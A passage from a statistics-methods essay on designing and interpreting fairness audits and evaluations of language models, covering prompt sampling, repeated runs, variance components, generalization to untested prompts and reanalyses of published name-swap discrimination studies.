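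The odds ratio rose from 1.04 to 1.07 because the corrected analysis compares the odds of acceptance for a single abstract, while the uncorrected one compares acceptance rates over all abstracts together. The single-abstract ratio is further from 1 when abstracts differ as much as these do, with many that GPT-3.5 almost always accepts or rejects. The rise therefore does not mean that the corrected analysis found a larger bias.

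Even 225,000 decisions cannot establish a small effect of prestige with only ten universities per tier. But "no evidence" is a little too strong. The table compares each tier with the middle one, while the largest difference, 1.7 percentage points, is between the top and low tiers. The published p-values imply that this difference is about two standard errors, with a p-value near 0.05. Because it is the largest of three possible comparisons, it is only weak evidence of an effect.

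The data also rule out a large effect for these abstracts. The 95% interval for the difference between the top and low tiers runs from about 0 to 3.4 points. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* cites a corresponding difference of 12.5 points for human reviewers in earlier reports. Other audits may still find more bias. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that language models were significantly more likely to reject identical papers when they came from less prestigious institutions.

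### One set of responses, several effective sample sizes

A set of responses has no single effective sample size, because the design effect depends on the comparison. Żatuchin (2026) applies this correctly in *Who Gets Named*. Żatuchin, whose company measures how brands appear in AI answers, put 120 questions, such as who the best estate agent in a city is, to each of four language models five times. Whether an answer named a person had an ICC of 0.258 within questions. With 20 answers per question, the design effect is 5.90, so the 2,400 answers are equivalent to 407 independent ones.

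Żatuchin uses this correction to compare cities or professions, because each question concerns only one city or profession. Applying it to comparisons between models would make them less precise, when they should be more precise because all four models answered every question. Żatuchin therefore tests those comparisons within questions.

In the nested version of the 20-prompt audit, the 400 responses estimate the gap between women and men about as precisely as 22 independent responses would, compared with about 1,350 in the crossed version.

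The same dataset, with the same clusters, can be worth a different number of independent observations depending on the statistic being estimated. In an experiment with documents, *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) found that 1,000 rows were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and 621 for the 95th percentile.

### Dividing 400 responses between prompts and runs

For the crossed audit, the formula for the variance of the gap can be rewritten in terms of the total number of responses, N:

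variance of the estimated gap = σ²v / P + 4σ²e / N

With 400 responses, the second term is 4 × 0.10 / 400 = 0.001 however the auditor divides them between prompts and runs. The first term shrinks only when the auditor adds prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for LLM judges. At a fixed number of calls, using more items reduces the variance from differences between items, while ordinary noise between calls stays constant.

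All the designs in the following table use 400 responses. The last column shows how precisely each design would estimate the prompt-by-group variance, whose true value is 0.04.

| Prompts | Runs per prompt with each name | Standard error of the gap | Chance of detecting a gap of 0.08 | Standard error of the prompt-by-group variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.055 | 28% | 0.020 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.045 | 41% | 0.018 |
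| 100 | 2 | 0.037 | 56% | 0.022 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.035 | 63% | cannot be estimated |

Running 200 prompts once each gives the most precise estimate of the gap. Running 100 prompts twice each is almost as good, and it also lets the auditor estimate how much the gap varies.

With only 20 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.04 / 20) = 0.045, however many runs the auditor adds. With 40 prompts, a standard error of 0.045 takes 400 responses. An auditor who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap of 0.08 needs at least about 50 prompts, even with unlimited runs. With ten runs per name, about 75 prompts are enough, or 1,500 responses in total. With one run per name, the auditor needs about 300 prompts but only 600 responses.

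In the nested audit with 20 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 0.43 however many runs each prompt gets, and the 20 runs per prompt in the earlier example had already brought it that low. The same kind of limit applies to medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. With five clinics per treatment and an ICC above 0.079, no number of patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, according to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*.

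### When prompts cost more than runs

These comparisons count only responses. A good prompt can take time to write and check, which makes repeated runs more attractive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs that gives the most precise average score for a given amount of money. The same reasoning, applied to the gap in a crossed audit, gives:

best number of runs per name = √((σ²e / σ²v) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a response))

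In the example, σ²e / σ²v is 2.5. If a prompt costs as much as 40 responses, the best number of runs is √(2.5 × 40) = 10. The original design's ten runs per name would then be sensible, but the auditor would still need more than 20 prompts. Small errors in the number of runs hardly matter. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, using five runs instead of the optimal 16 widened the interval by only 1.3%.

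When the ICC is high, repeated runs add little precision to the chatbot's average score. Compared with one run per prompt, unlimited runs can divide the variance by at most 1/ICC, so with an ICC of 0.90 the standard error can fall by only 5%. Zhou and colleagues found that repetition could narrow the interval by 14% for a typical model and by 23% at most. Repeated runs can help much more with the gap, whose formula does not contain the ICC. In the 20-prompt audit, the gap's standard error falls by 59%, from 0.110 with one run per name to 0.045 with unlimited runs. It falls this far because the between-prompt variance cancels out of the gap, and the variance between runs is large compared with the variance that remains.

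### What only repeated runs can show

Running many prompts once each gives a good estimate of the average gap and a valid standard error for it, but it doesn't show how much the gap varies from prompt to prompt.

One run per name is nearly useless for studying a single prompt. The measured gap on the cover letter prompt then has a standard error of 0.45 points, more than twice the standard deviation of the true gaps. The standard error falls to 0.14 with ten runs per name and to 0.045 with 100. An auditor who suspects a problem with a particular prompt should run that prompt many more times.

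Repeated runs matter differently when the tester cares only about a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact score. But a tester who has seen only one run per task can't know that the others agree, so a valid interval for the score must still be wide.

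One way to use 1,100 responses is to run all 880 tasks once and repeat 220 of them, chosen at random before any results are known. If the two runs of a task rarely give different results, the tester can justify a narrower interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, this method gave narrower intervals on average than drawing 1,100 runs at random from the full set, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

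Repeated runs help only if each one produces a new response. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had language models judge the same replies three times, the service relaying the requests returned stored answers in 99.8% of cases. The judges looked perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the repeated responses had the same identifiers. An auditor should check these identifiers before interpreting an ICC of 1.

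### Planning with generalizability theory

The calculations above use variances that an auditor doesn't know in advance. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, handles this in two steps. A generalizability study, or G-study, collects a first set of scores and estimates how much variance comes from each source. A decision study, or D-study, then uses these estimates to project the precision of other designs without collecting new data.

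Kishore's tutorial works through both steps with simulated ratings of 120 short texts written by learners of English. The G-study uses three language models, four wordings of the scoring instruction and five runs of each combination.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between texts | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Some models rating more generously | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Some wordings producing higher ratings | 0.053 | 3.3% |
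| Models ranking the texts differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Wordings ranking the texts differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Rankings that depend on the combination of model and wording | 0.072 | 4.5% |
| Generosity that depends on the combination of model and wording | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| Differences between runs | 0.108 | 6.7% |

The tutorial's aim is to rank the texts, so differences between texts are the signal. A model that rates every text one point higher does no harm, but models or wordings that rank the texts differently do. For two wordings, two models and one run, the D-study divides each of these variances by the number of conditions it is averaged over:

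error variance = 0.052 / 2 + 0.154 / 2 + 0.072 / 4 + 0.108 / 4 = 0.148

reliability = 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.148) = 0.88

Five runs of one model with one wording would give a reliability of only 0.78, even though that is five ratings per text instead of four. Using all 60 ratings per text gives 0.94, barely more than the 0.93 from the 12 ratings produced by running each model with each wording once.

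Some of these projections are much less certain than they look. For example, the variance of 0.053 between wordings has a very wide interval, which reaches 0.996. This uncertainty doesn't affect the ranking, but it matters when the exact rating does, such as when learners need a certain score to pass. Differences in generosity between wordings then count as error too. The reliability of a single rating is 0.67 in that case, but it would be 0.43 if the wording variance were at the top of its interval. Kishore therefore recommends six to ten wordings.

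Real data can point to very different designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* applies both steps to several benchmarks. On AILuminate, where language models judge whether replies are safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judging instruction contributed less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings was projected to reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and running every combination eight times was projected to reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

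On MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored with an answer key and no judge, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. The best plan was therefore to ask as many different questions as possible and to vary the wording only after using them all. For the same number of calls, asking each question three times made the error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large.

For the 20-prompt audit, the D-study formula is the formula for the variance of the gap. The auditor first needs to estimate the prompt-by-group variance, which a small pilot measures imprecisely. With 20 prompts and three runs per name, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.036 around the true value of 0.04, and about one pilot in eight would give an estimate of zero or less. An auditor who took a zero literally would conclude that a few prompts with many runs are enough. It is safer to plan for a larger variance than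 the pilot suggests and to spend any spare money on more prompts.

### Disagreement between judges

More prompts can't remove every error either. Anand used 350,000 judgements to study benchmarks that compare AI systems by having a language model score their replies. One judge may favour a particular system more than another judge does. If a benchmark uses a single judge, that preference affects the scores on every question, so adding prompts does not average it out.

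With one judge and unlimited questions, the reliability approaches a ceiling:

ceiling = variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of the judges' preferences for particular systems)

The ceiling on a single judge's reliability depends on which judges the tester considers acceptable. On questions from MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, it was 0.600 for a panel of nine judges that deliberately included a weak one and an outdated one. For the six current judges on the panel it was 0.798, so a single judge still couldn't reach 0.80 with any number of questions, but five judges could with 30 questions.

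It also depends on what the judges have to do. When Anand asked them to pick the better of two replies instead of giving a score from 0 to 5, the ceiling rose to 0.986, although this test had only 11 systems. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first, so a tester has to present each pair in both orders.

A fairness audit has the same weakness if judges disagree about the gap itself. Suppose a chatbot writes slightly more warmly to women, and one judge likes warm, informal replies while another prefers brief ones. The two judges would find different gaps in the same responses. If the gaps that different judges find have a standard deviation of 0.05, an auditor who wants a result that doesn't depend on the judge can't get the standard error below 0.05 with one judge. With 200 prompts and one run per name, the standard error is 0.061, instead of the 0.035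 it would be if judges agreed about the gap. Having five judges score the same 400 responses lowers it to 0.041.

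## Whether a finding holds for prompts that were not tested

An auditor who measures a gap between women and men on 20 prompts usually wants to draw a conclusion about the chatbot, which answers millions of other prompts. Psychologists who study language have argued about this kind of generalization for decades, because they test a few dozen words or sentences and draw conclusions about a whole language.

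### Clark's argument about words

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people recognise nouns faster than verbs. The psychologist shows the same 20 nouns and 20 verbs to 24 volunteers, averages each volunteer's times for nouns and for verbs, and finds that nearly everyone was faster on the nouns. A test on these 24 pairs of averages shows whether other volunteers would probably also be faster on the same nouns. It does not show that people recognise nouns faster in general, because these 20 nouns may happen to be shorter or more familiar than the verbs. Adding volunteers would not solve this problem, since they would all see the same 40 words.

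Herbert Clark named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). Clark argued that if the words are a sample, a test that treats them as fixed supports no claim about other words. *Tijdschrift voor Taalbeheersing. Jaargang 27*, a volume of a Dutch journal on language use, quotes Clark as saying that "almost everyone" in language research had made the mistake.

Clark recommended a test that counts both the volunteers and the words as samples. It combines two F ratios, each of which compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance. F1 uses the variation between volunteers, and F2 uses the variation between words:

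min F′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

If F1 is 6 and F2 is 5 in the noun experiment, each exceeds its significance threshold (about 4.3 and 4.1). But min F′ is 30/11, or about 2.7, which is below its threshold of 4.0.

Many researchers then reported F1 and F2 separately and accepted a result when both were significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, found that 120 of 124 relevant articles in five volumes of a leading journal did so without giving min F′. They note that Clark never recommended this practice and that it produces too many false findings. Relying on either ratio alone can be much worse. In extreme cases simulated by Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, it produced false findings at least ten times as often as intended.

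### What matching removes and what it leaves

The noun experiment is nested because each word belongs to only one condition. Differences between words therefore affect the comparison between conditions, as between-prompt variance does in a nested audit. Many experiments avoid this by pairing each word with a similar one in the other condition, or by counterbalancing, in which every word appears in both conditions but each volunteer sees it in only one. Raaijmakers and colleagues argue that in such designs F1 is the correct test in many cases and that a separate test on words is unnecessary.

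Matching and counterbalancing work well against differences in difficulty, because a hard word slows people in both conditions, just as a hard prompt lowers the scores of both women and men in a crossed audit. But the experimental treatment can also have a larger effect on some words than on others, and neither method removes that variation. *A further look at "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (2003) discusses the case where only some of the items in a counterbalanced design show the effect.

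Suppose the chatbot in the audit favours women by 0.40 points on one prompt in five and treats women and men alike on the rest, so the average gap is 0.08. A sample of 20 prompts would contain four affected prompts on average, but about one sample in six would contain at most one or at least seven. The average gap in those samples would be at most 0.02 or at least 0.14, even without any variation between runs. An auditor who treated the 20 prompts as fixed would miss this uncertainty.

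Clark's argument therefore still applies to a crossed audit, but the relevant variance is the prompt-by-group variance, which an analysis with a random slope for prompts accounts for.

### The GSM-Symbolic reanalysis

A test of mathematical reasoning in language models shows what can happen when researchers ignore the uncertainty due to the questions. Models may have seen GSM8K, a public set of school maths problems, during training. To check for this, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of its questions into templates and produced 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models they tested did worse on the 5,000 variants than on the 100 originals, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

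Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, all with openly available weights. For each one, they fitted a logistic mixed model with a random intercept for each template, then bootstrapped the templates 2,000 times. Each resampled template included both its original and its variants, so the intervals reflect differences between templates in how much accuracy fell, even though the mixed model has no random slope.

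Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change in accuracy, even before correcting for testing 20 models. The large number of variants made the comparison look more precise than it was. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, half of the variance in its results lies between templates, and it answers each question once. Even if the variants were no harder or easier than the originals on any template, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. With 1,000 variants per template instead of 50, the standard error would fall only to 2.8 points, because there would still be only 100 originals.

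The agreement among the 25 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the originals were slightly easier for some incidental reason, every model would do worse on the variants. Długosz and colleagues found such a reason, which is that the variants tend to contain larger numbers. When they controlled for number size, the change in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

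The reanalysis shows that 5,000 questions built from 100 templates cannot support a general claim as firmly as 5,000 unrelated questions could. It found significant results for eight of the 20 models, far more than the one expected by chance, although these results are not independent because the models shared the same questions. The other 12 models may also have been affected. The reanalysis tested older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about current systems.

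### Three claims about the gap

The same audit can support a claim about the prompts it used, about the average over a wider population of prompts, or about a single new prompt. These claims have different margins of error. Suppose the 20-prompt audit gives an estimated gap of 0.08 and its variance estimates equal the true values.

| Claim | Variance of the error | Square root | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
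| The gap on these 20 prompts | 2σ²e / (R × P) = 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| The average gap over the population of prompts | (σ²v + 2σ²e/R) / P = 0.003 | 0.055 | −0.03 to 0.19 |
| The gap on the next prompt | σ²v + (σ²v + 2σ²e/R) / P = 0.043 | 0.207 | −0.35 to 0.51 |

The chatbot does better for women on these 20 prompts, and chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. The average difference over the whole population of prompts could still be zero or slightly in favour of men, and the auditor can say very little about the difference on the next prompt.

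The last row shows a prediction range for the true gap of one new prompt. The range allows for both the prompt's difference from the average, v, and error in the estimated average. The multiplier is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96 because the auditor has only 20 prompts from which to estimate how much gaps vary.

Testing more prompts could narrow the range for the average as much as the auditor liked, but it would hardly narrow the prediction range, because individual prompts would still differ from the average. Even with unlimited prompts, the prediction range would run from −0.31 to 0.47.

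If the true gaps follow a bell curve with an average of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.20, zero lies 0.4 standard deviations below the average. About 34% of new prompts would therefore favour men instead of women, many of them only slightly. Men would do better by more than 0.10 points on about 18% of prompts, and women by more than 0.10 points on about 46%.

The 34% is uncertain. With 20 prompts, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of the gap runs from about 0.12 to 0.33. Even if the average gap really is 0.08, the share of prompts that reverse it could be anywhere from 25% to 40%. If the average were at the lower end of its own interval, most prompts would favour men.

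Replacing this calculation with a count of the observed gaps that favour men, out of 20, tends to overestimate how many prompts truly favour men, because variation between runs can reverse the sign of a small gap. In the example, 37% of observed gaps would be expected to favour men. If every prompt had the same true gap of 0.08, so that none truly favoured men, the observed gap would still favour men on about 29% of prompts with ten runs per name and 43% with one.

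The calculation also assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, an assumption that matters much less for the average. In the earlier case where one prompt in five has a gap of 0.40 and the others have none, the standard deviation of the gap is 0.16. A bell curve with that standard deviation would put 31% of prompts below zero, although the chatbot never favours men. A plot of the 20 observed gaps may reveal such an uneven pattern, but only if the auditor has enough runs to tell a gap of 0.40 from noise.

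The average gap is even harder to notice for users who compare only two replies. When a woman and a man each get one reply to the same new prompt, the difference in scores has a standard deviation of 0.49, and the man's reply is better about 44% of the time.

### Why the intraclass correlation is missing from these figures

None of the formulas in the table contains the between-prompt variance. This variance largely determines the ICC, but in a crossed audit it cancels, for new prompts as well as tested ones. A new prompt may be much harder than any of the 20 tested, but it will be harder for both women and men, so the auditor cannot use the ICC to predict how the gap will change.

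The three audits in the following table each have an ICC of 0.89, an estimated gap of 0.08, a between-prompt variance of 0.90 and a residual of 0.11. They differ only in how much of the residual comes from runs and how much from gaps.

| Prompt-by-group variance | Variance between runs | 95% interval for the average gap | Prompts that favour men | Prediction range for the next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
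| 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.15 | none | 0.01 to 0.15 |
| 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 34% | −0.35 to 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.01 | −0.22 to 0.38 | 45% | −1.28 to 1.44 |

In the top row, the finding applies to every prompt in the population. In the bottom row, the average is almost useless for predicting the result on any particular prompt, and another auditor's 20 prompts could easily average out in the opposite direction. The auditor can't tell from the ICC which row applies, because it only rules out prompt-by-group variances larger than 0.44, the limit that the residual imposes.

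### The population that the prompts represent

All of this assumes that the 20 prompts come from some larger population, but a formula can't determine which one. It might be every request users send to the chatbot, every request for writing help, or every request where a poor answer could lead to someone losing a job or a home. The average gap could differ between these populations, and readers can't tell which one a claim about "prompts in general" refers to.

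The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* (2020) that researchers routinely make claims much wider than their statistics support. They treat the people in an experiment as a random sample but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly mean to generalise over those too. One example is a study in which people read words related to cleanliness before judging the morality of some short stories. A cautious conclusion would mention the particular students, the 40 words and the six moral dilemmas, rather than claim that cleanliness makes moral judgements less severe in general.

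Yarkoni suggests treating a factor as fixed if changing it would turn a repeat of the study into a different study, and as random if it could change without altering the research question. If a second auditor tested the same chatbot with 20 new prompts, most readers would regard that as a repeat of the first audit, so the analysis should treat prompts as random.

Ignoring differences between people or between stimuli can distort results substantially. Yarkoni simulated 20 experiments on reaction times, each with 20 new people and 200 trials per person. A model that ignored differences between people gave intervals so narrow that most of the other experiments' estimates fell well outside any one experiment's interval. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed brain-imaging experiments and found much smaller standardised effects when the model treated the stimuli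 as a sample. It attributes the problem to small stimulus sets, and notes that researchers who would never compare five people with five others often compare that few pictures or words.

In *Random effects won't solve the problem of generalizability*, a commentary published with Yarkoni's article, Adam Bear and Jonathan Phillips object that random effects assume a random draw, which many common designs don't include. Researchers choose stimuli for a reason, so the stimuli differ systematically, and treating them as random in the statistical model doesn't make them representative.

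The objection is valid for most audits. An auditor writing 20 prompts will think of some kinds of request much more readily than others. The standard error of 0.055 measures how much the estimate would vary if the auditor wrote another 20 the same way. It doesn't account for any difference between the prompts auditors think of and the ones users send, and that difference would remain even with 2,000 prompts.

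But this is a poor reason to treat the prompts as fixed again, which would reduce the standard error to 0.032 and make the overconfidence worse. Yarkoni describes fixed and random as two idealisations and says the choice should depend on which is closer to reality. For a claim about untested prompts, random is closer. The auditor can treat 0.055 as the minimum uncertainty for such a claim, and then argue separately that the tested prompts are typical.

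Sometimes the population is small enough to list. If a company's product can send only 50 different prompts and the auditor tests 20 of them at random, 30 are left to be uncertain about. The sampling part of the variance shrinks by the fraction of the population left untested, 30/50, and the standard error becomes

√(0.04 / 20 × 30/50 + 0.001) = 0.047

This lies between 0.055, the value for an unlimited population of prompts, and 0.032, the value when the auditor has tested every prompt. The difference between "random" and "fixed" is therefore partly a matter of degree.

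### One name for a whole demographic group

The names in an audit are also a sample. Gary Wells and Paul Windschitl warned social psychologists in 1999 against using only one or two stimuli to represent a whole category. If one man and one woman play the roles in an experiment on gender, any difference in the results could come from their looks, their voices or other traits particular to those two people. An audit that uses Emily for all women and Greg for all men has the same problem.

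Each prompt in the running example has its own pair of names, so the prompt-by-group variance includes the effects of those particular names. Suppose these effects account for 0.01 of the 0.04. If the auditor had used one pair throughout, they would shift the gap on all 20 prompts by the same amount. The gaps would then look more consistent, and the calculated standard error would fall from 0.055 to 0.050. But the real uncertainty about the gap between women and men in general would rise to √(0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.112, and the auditor could not detect this from the data.

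If an auditor uses a single cover letter request to represent all job applications, they can't tell whether a finding is specific to that request or applies to job applications in general. The auditor needs at least two requests of each kind to estimate how much results vary between requests, and two give only a very rough estimate.

### Written, generated and sampled prompts

Researchers who write their own prompts can include a rare but serious situation, such as an eviction, and make sure that only the name points to a demographic group. A gap on such prompts shows that the chatbot can treat women and men differently, which may be enough to justify an investigation. To say how large the gap is in ordinary use, the researchers also need evidence, from something other than the scores, that their prompts resemble ordinary use.

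A language model can write hundreds of prompts in minutes, but they may be less varied than their number suggests. Suppose an auditor gives a model ten seed tasks and asks for 20 prompts based on each, then runs all 200 prompts once per name. If the 200 prompts were unrelated, the gap would have a standard error of 0.035. If 0.03 of the prompt-by-group variance of 0.04 lies between the seed tasks, the correct figure is

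√(0.03 / 10 + 0.01 / 200 + 0.20 / 200) = 0.064

The auditor can get this right by resampling whole seed tasks, as Długosz and colleagues did with templates. Even then, the finding covers only prompts that the same model would write from similar seeds. Generated prompts can also caricature the people they imitate, as the mock misspellings in Zhong and colleagues' prompts do.

Prompts from real conversations come closest to a random sample. In October 2024 OpenAI published *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, a study of how ChatGPT's replies depend on the user's name across 66 kinds of task. The researchers generated replies to the same real requests under different user names, and used a second language model to look for differences and harmful stereotypes. OpenAI reported that quality did not differ overall between demographic groups and that fewer than 1% of the differences linked to names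 reflected a harmful stereotype. Open-ended tasks such as writing a story produced more stereotypes than others.

A random sample of this kind supports a claim about the average request in the records it was drawn from, but that claim doesn't automatically extend to another chatbot, another language or the requests people will send next year. Like other name-swap audits, the study also leaves out the effects of differences in how each group writes.

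Common requests dominate an average over real traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 concerns an eviction, a random sample of 2,000 will contain about two. A serious gap in how the model handles those conversations would barely change the average, so the auditor would probably not notice it. Researchers who care about rare, serious cases have to seek them out and report them separately.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's chatbot conversations. Public collections exist, but their contributors may use chatbots differently from other people. Auditors can still use these collections to check whether handwritten prompts have a realistic length, tone and mix of tasks.

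### Weighting by type of task

If the auditor knows how common each type of task is, a set of handwritten prompts can give a better estimate for real use. Suppose ten of the 20 prompts ask for a piece of writing and have an average gap of 0.16, while ten ask a legal question and have an average gap of zero. The plain average is 0.08. If 80% of the relevant requests from users concern writing, the weighted average is

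0.80 × 0.16 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.128

If the shares were reversed, it would be 0.032. The difference comes only from the population, since the chatbot behaves the same way in both cases.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the ten writing prompts. Taking type into account, the standard error is 0.052 for the plain average and 0.060 for the weighted one. An auditor who knows the shares beforehand can avoid this loss of precision by stratifying, which means choosing the number of prompts of each type in advance. With 16 writing prompts and four legal ones, the standard error of the weighted average is again 0.052.

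Four legal prompts are too few to show much about legal questions. An auditor who wants a separate result for each of the two types of prompt should include similar numbers of both and apply weights only when calculating the overall average.

Weighting corrects only the mix of prompt types. If the auditor's legal prompts are all about leases, giving them more weight doesn't make them represent questions about divorce or immigration. If the audit has no medical prompts, weighting can't make up for their absence, and the auditor has to leave medical requests out of the claim.

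### Conclusions when the audit finds no gap

The difference between an average and a single prompt matters just as much when an audit appears to show that a chatbot is unbiased. In the example, the estimate of 0.08 is not significant as an average over the population. Many reports would call this "no evidence of bias", but it means only that the audit did not detect a gap. A very small audit could miss a gap even if the chatbot were badly biased.

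Before claiming that a gap is small, the auditor must decide what "small" means. Suppose a gap of less than 0.25 points would make no practical difference to users. The interval for the average gap, from −0.03 to 0.19, lies within that margin, so the auditor can say that the average gap is too small to matter. This is a stronger claim than "no significant gap", and the same data support it.

The prediction range, from −0.35 to 0.51, goes beyond the margin in both directions. On about a quarter of all prompts the gap exceeds 0.25 points, usually in favour of women and sometimes in favour of men. A finding that the chatbot gives women and men equally good answers would be correct on average but not for those prompts.

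The following table lists wordings that an audit with a crossed design can justify and what each one requires. In a nested audit, a claim about an average over a population also requires the between-prompt variance, and claims about single prompts are impossible.

| Result | Permitted wording | Design | Variance estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap found | "On these prompts, the chatbot did better for women's names." | Repeated runs of every prompt | Between runs |
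| Gap found | "On average over requests of this kind, the chatbot does better for women's names." | Many prompts from a stated population, with several names per group | Of the observed gaps across prompts, which combines the prompt-by-group variance and the variance between runs |
| Gap found | "The chatbot does better for women's names on most requests of this kind." | As for the average, plus repeated runs of at least some prompts | Prompt-by-group variance, separated from the variance between runs, and a check on the shape of its distribution |
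| No gap found | "We did not detect a gap." | Any, with the interval reported | Those for the average, or only between runs if the claim stops at these prompts |
| No gap found | "On these prompts, any gap is smaller than 0.25 points." | Repeated runs, with the margin set in advance | Between runs, with the whole interval inside the margin |
| No gap found | "The average gap over requests of this kind is smaller than 0.25 points." | Many prompts from a stated population, with several names per group and the margin set in advance | Of the observed gaps across prompts, with the whole interval inside the margin |
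| No gap found | "On nearly all requests of this kind, the gap is smaller than 0.25 points." | As for the average, plus repeated runs of at least some prompts | Prompt-by-group variance, separated from the variance between runs, with the whole prediction range inside the margin |

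## Fairness audits of language models examined

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, a work visa or parole. Their statistical model let the gap between demographic groups vary from prompt to prompt, unlike the statistical models in some later audits.

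### Seventy decisions and 9,450 descriptions

A language model suggested 96 decision topics and wrote a template for each, with blanks for the person's age, race and gender. The researchers kept the 70 templates that followed their rules, one of which was that "yes" had to be the better outcome for the person. They filled the blanks with nine ages, five races and three genders. Each decision therefore appeared with the same 45 combinations of age and race for women, men and non-binary people, which makes 70 × 45 × 3 = 9,450 descriptions.

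The design is crossed, and the prompts are the 70 decisions, which differ in task. Each decision has 135 descriptions, so the 9,450 descriptions are not separate prompts. Within a decision, the 45 descriptions for each gender vary in age and race, so they are not repeated runs either. Tamkin and colleagues did not need repeated runs to estimate how often the model would answer "yes", because they read its probability of "yes" directly and converted it to log-odds.

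Their mixed model has fixed effects for age, race and gender, with a 60-year-old white man as the baseline. Each decision has a random intercept and its own random effects for the demographic variables, so the intervals allow for a gap that differs between decisions. A simpler method, averaging the differences calculated for each decision, gave very similar estimates and error bars.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to favour women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and less likely to favour people older than 60. A plot of individual decisions shows that it almost always favoured Black people over white people. Rewriting the templates in other styles changed the size of the differences but not their direction. Emotional language enlarged them, and a formal bulleted list reduced them.

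The average is taken over an unusual set of decisions. Only 60 of the 70 are distinct scenarios, and agreeing to go on a date appears twice while granting parole appears once. The versions of a decision may also differ beyond the demographic details, because a language model filled in the blanks and could tidy the grammar. One description of a 20-year-old woman who needs a kidney ends by asking about "this young patient", although the templates were not supposed to mention age. Such small differences should mostly average out over 45 pairs, but an auditor who uses one pair per prompt should compare the two texts word for word.

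### The same decisions with newer models

In October 2026, Havinga put the same 9,450 descriptions to six decision models, five of which favoured women by 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. For each combination of decision, age and race, Havinga subtracted the man's log-odds of "yes" from the woman's. Havinga then averaged the 45 differences for each decision to get its gap, and resampled the 70 gaps to get the intervals.

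A mixed model with a random intercept and random gender slopes for each decision gave the same estimates to the third decimal. The paper reports this model's estimates and intervals but not its intercept and slope variances. The intervals still give a rough estimate of how much the gap varies. For the model clef-flash, the 95% interval of 0.055 to 0.139 implies a standard error of 0.0214, and multiplying by √70 gives a standard deviation of 0.18 in the gap across decisions.

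| Model | Average gap in favour of women | Standard deviation of the gap across decisions | Decisions that favour men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.050 | 0.06 | 20% |
| pplx-decider | 0.080 | 0.17 | 32% |
| clef-flash | 0.097 | 0.18 | 29% |
| granite-switch | 0.082 | 0.12 | 24% |
| Kev | 0.058 | 0.09 | 25% |
| d1 | 0.018 | 0.08 | 41% |

The last column assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve. The values in the last two columns are upper limits, because they include variation among the 45 pairs within a decision. That variation probably adds little, since to account for half of clef-flash's variance, the differences within a decision would need a standard deviation of about 0.85, almost nine times the average gap.

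For every model, the gap varies across decisions by more than its average size. For a new decision of the same kind, the 95% prediction range for clef-flash's gap is −0.26 to 0.46. This means that if a man has a 50% chance of "yes", an otherwise identical woman would have a chance between 44% and 61%. Havinga's finding that five models favour women is well supported as an average over decisions like these, but it is a much weaker forecast for any one of them.

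On average, non-binary people had an advantage over men in all six models. The advantage was significant in five and largest in pplx-decider, at 0.210. The same calculation gives standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.36 for this gap, about twice those for the gap between women and men. Within each model, both comparisons use the same 70 decisions, so they share one between-prompt variance. An auditor who reported only that variance would miss a roughly threefold to fourfold difference in the prompt-by-group variance.

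### Pairing in the moral dilemmas

In another test, the language models rated how acceptable it would be to insult, harass, abuse or torture someone to prevent a disaster, using five disasters and ten wordings. To remove effects common to both ratings, Havinga subtracted the rating for a woman from the rating for a man under the same act, disaster and wording. Havinga then fitted a mixed model with random intercepts for disaster and wording to the differences.

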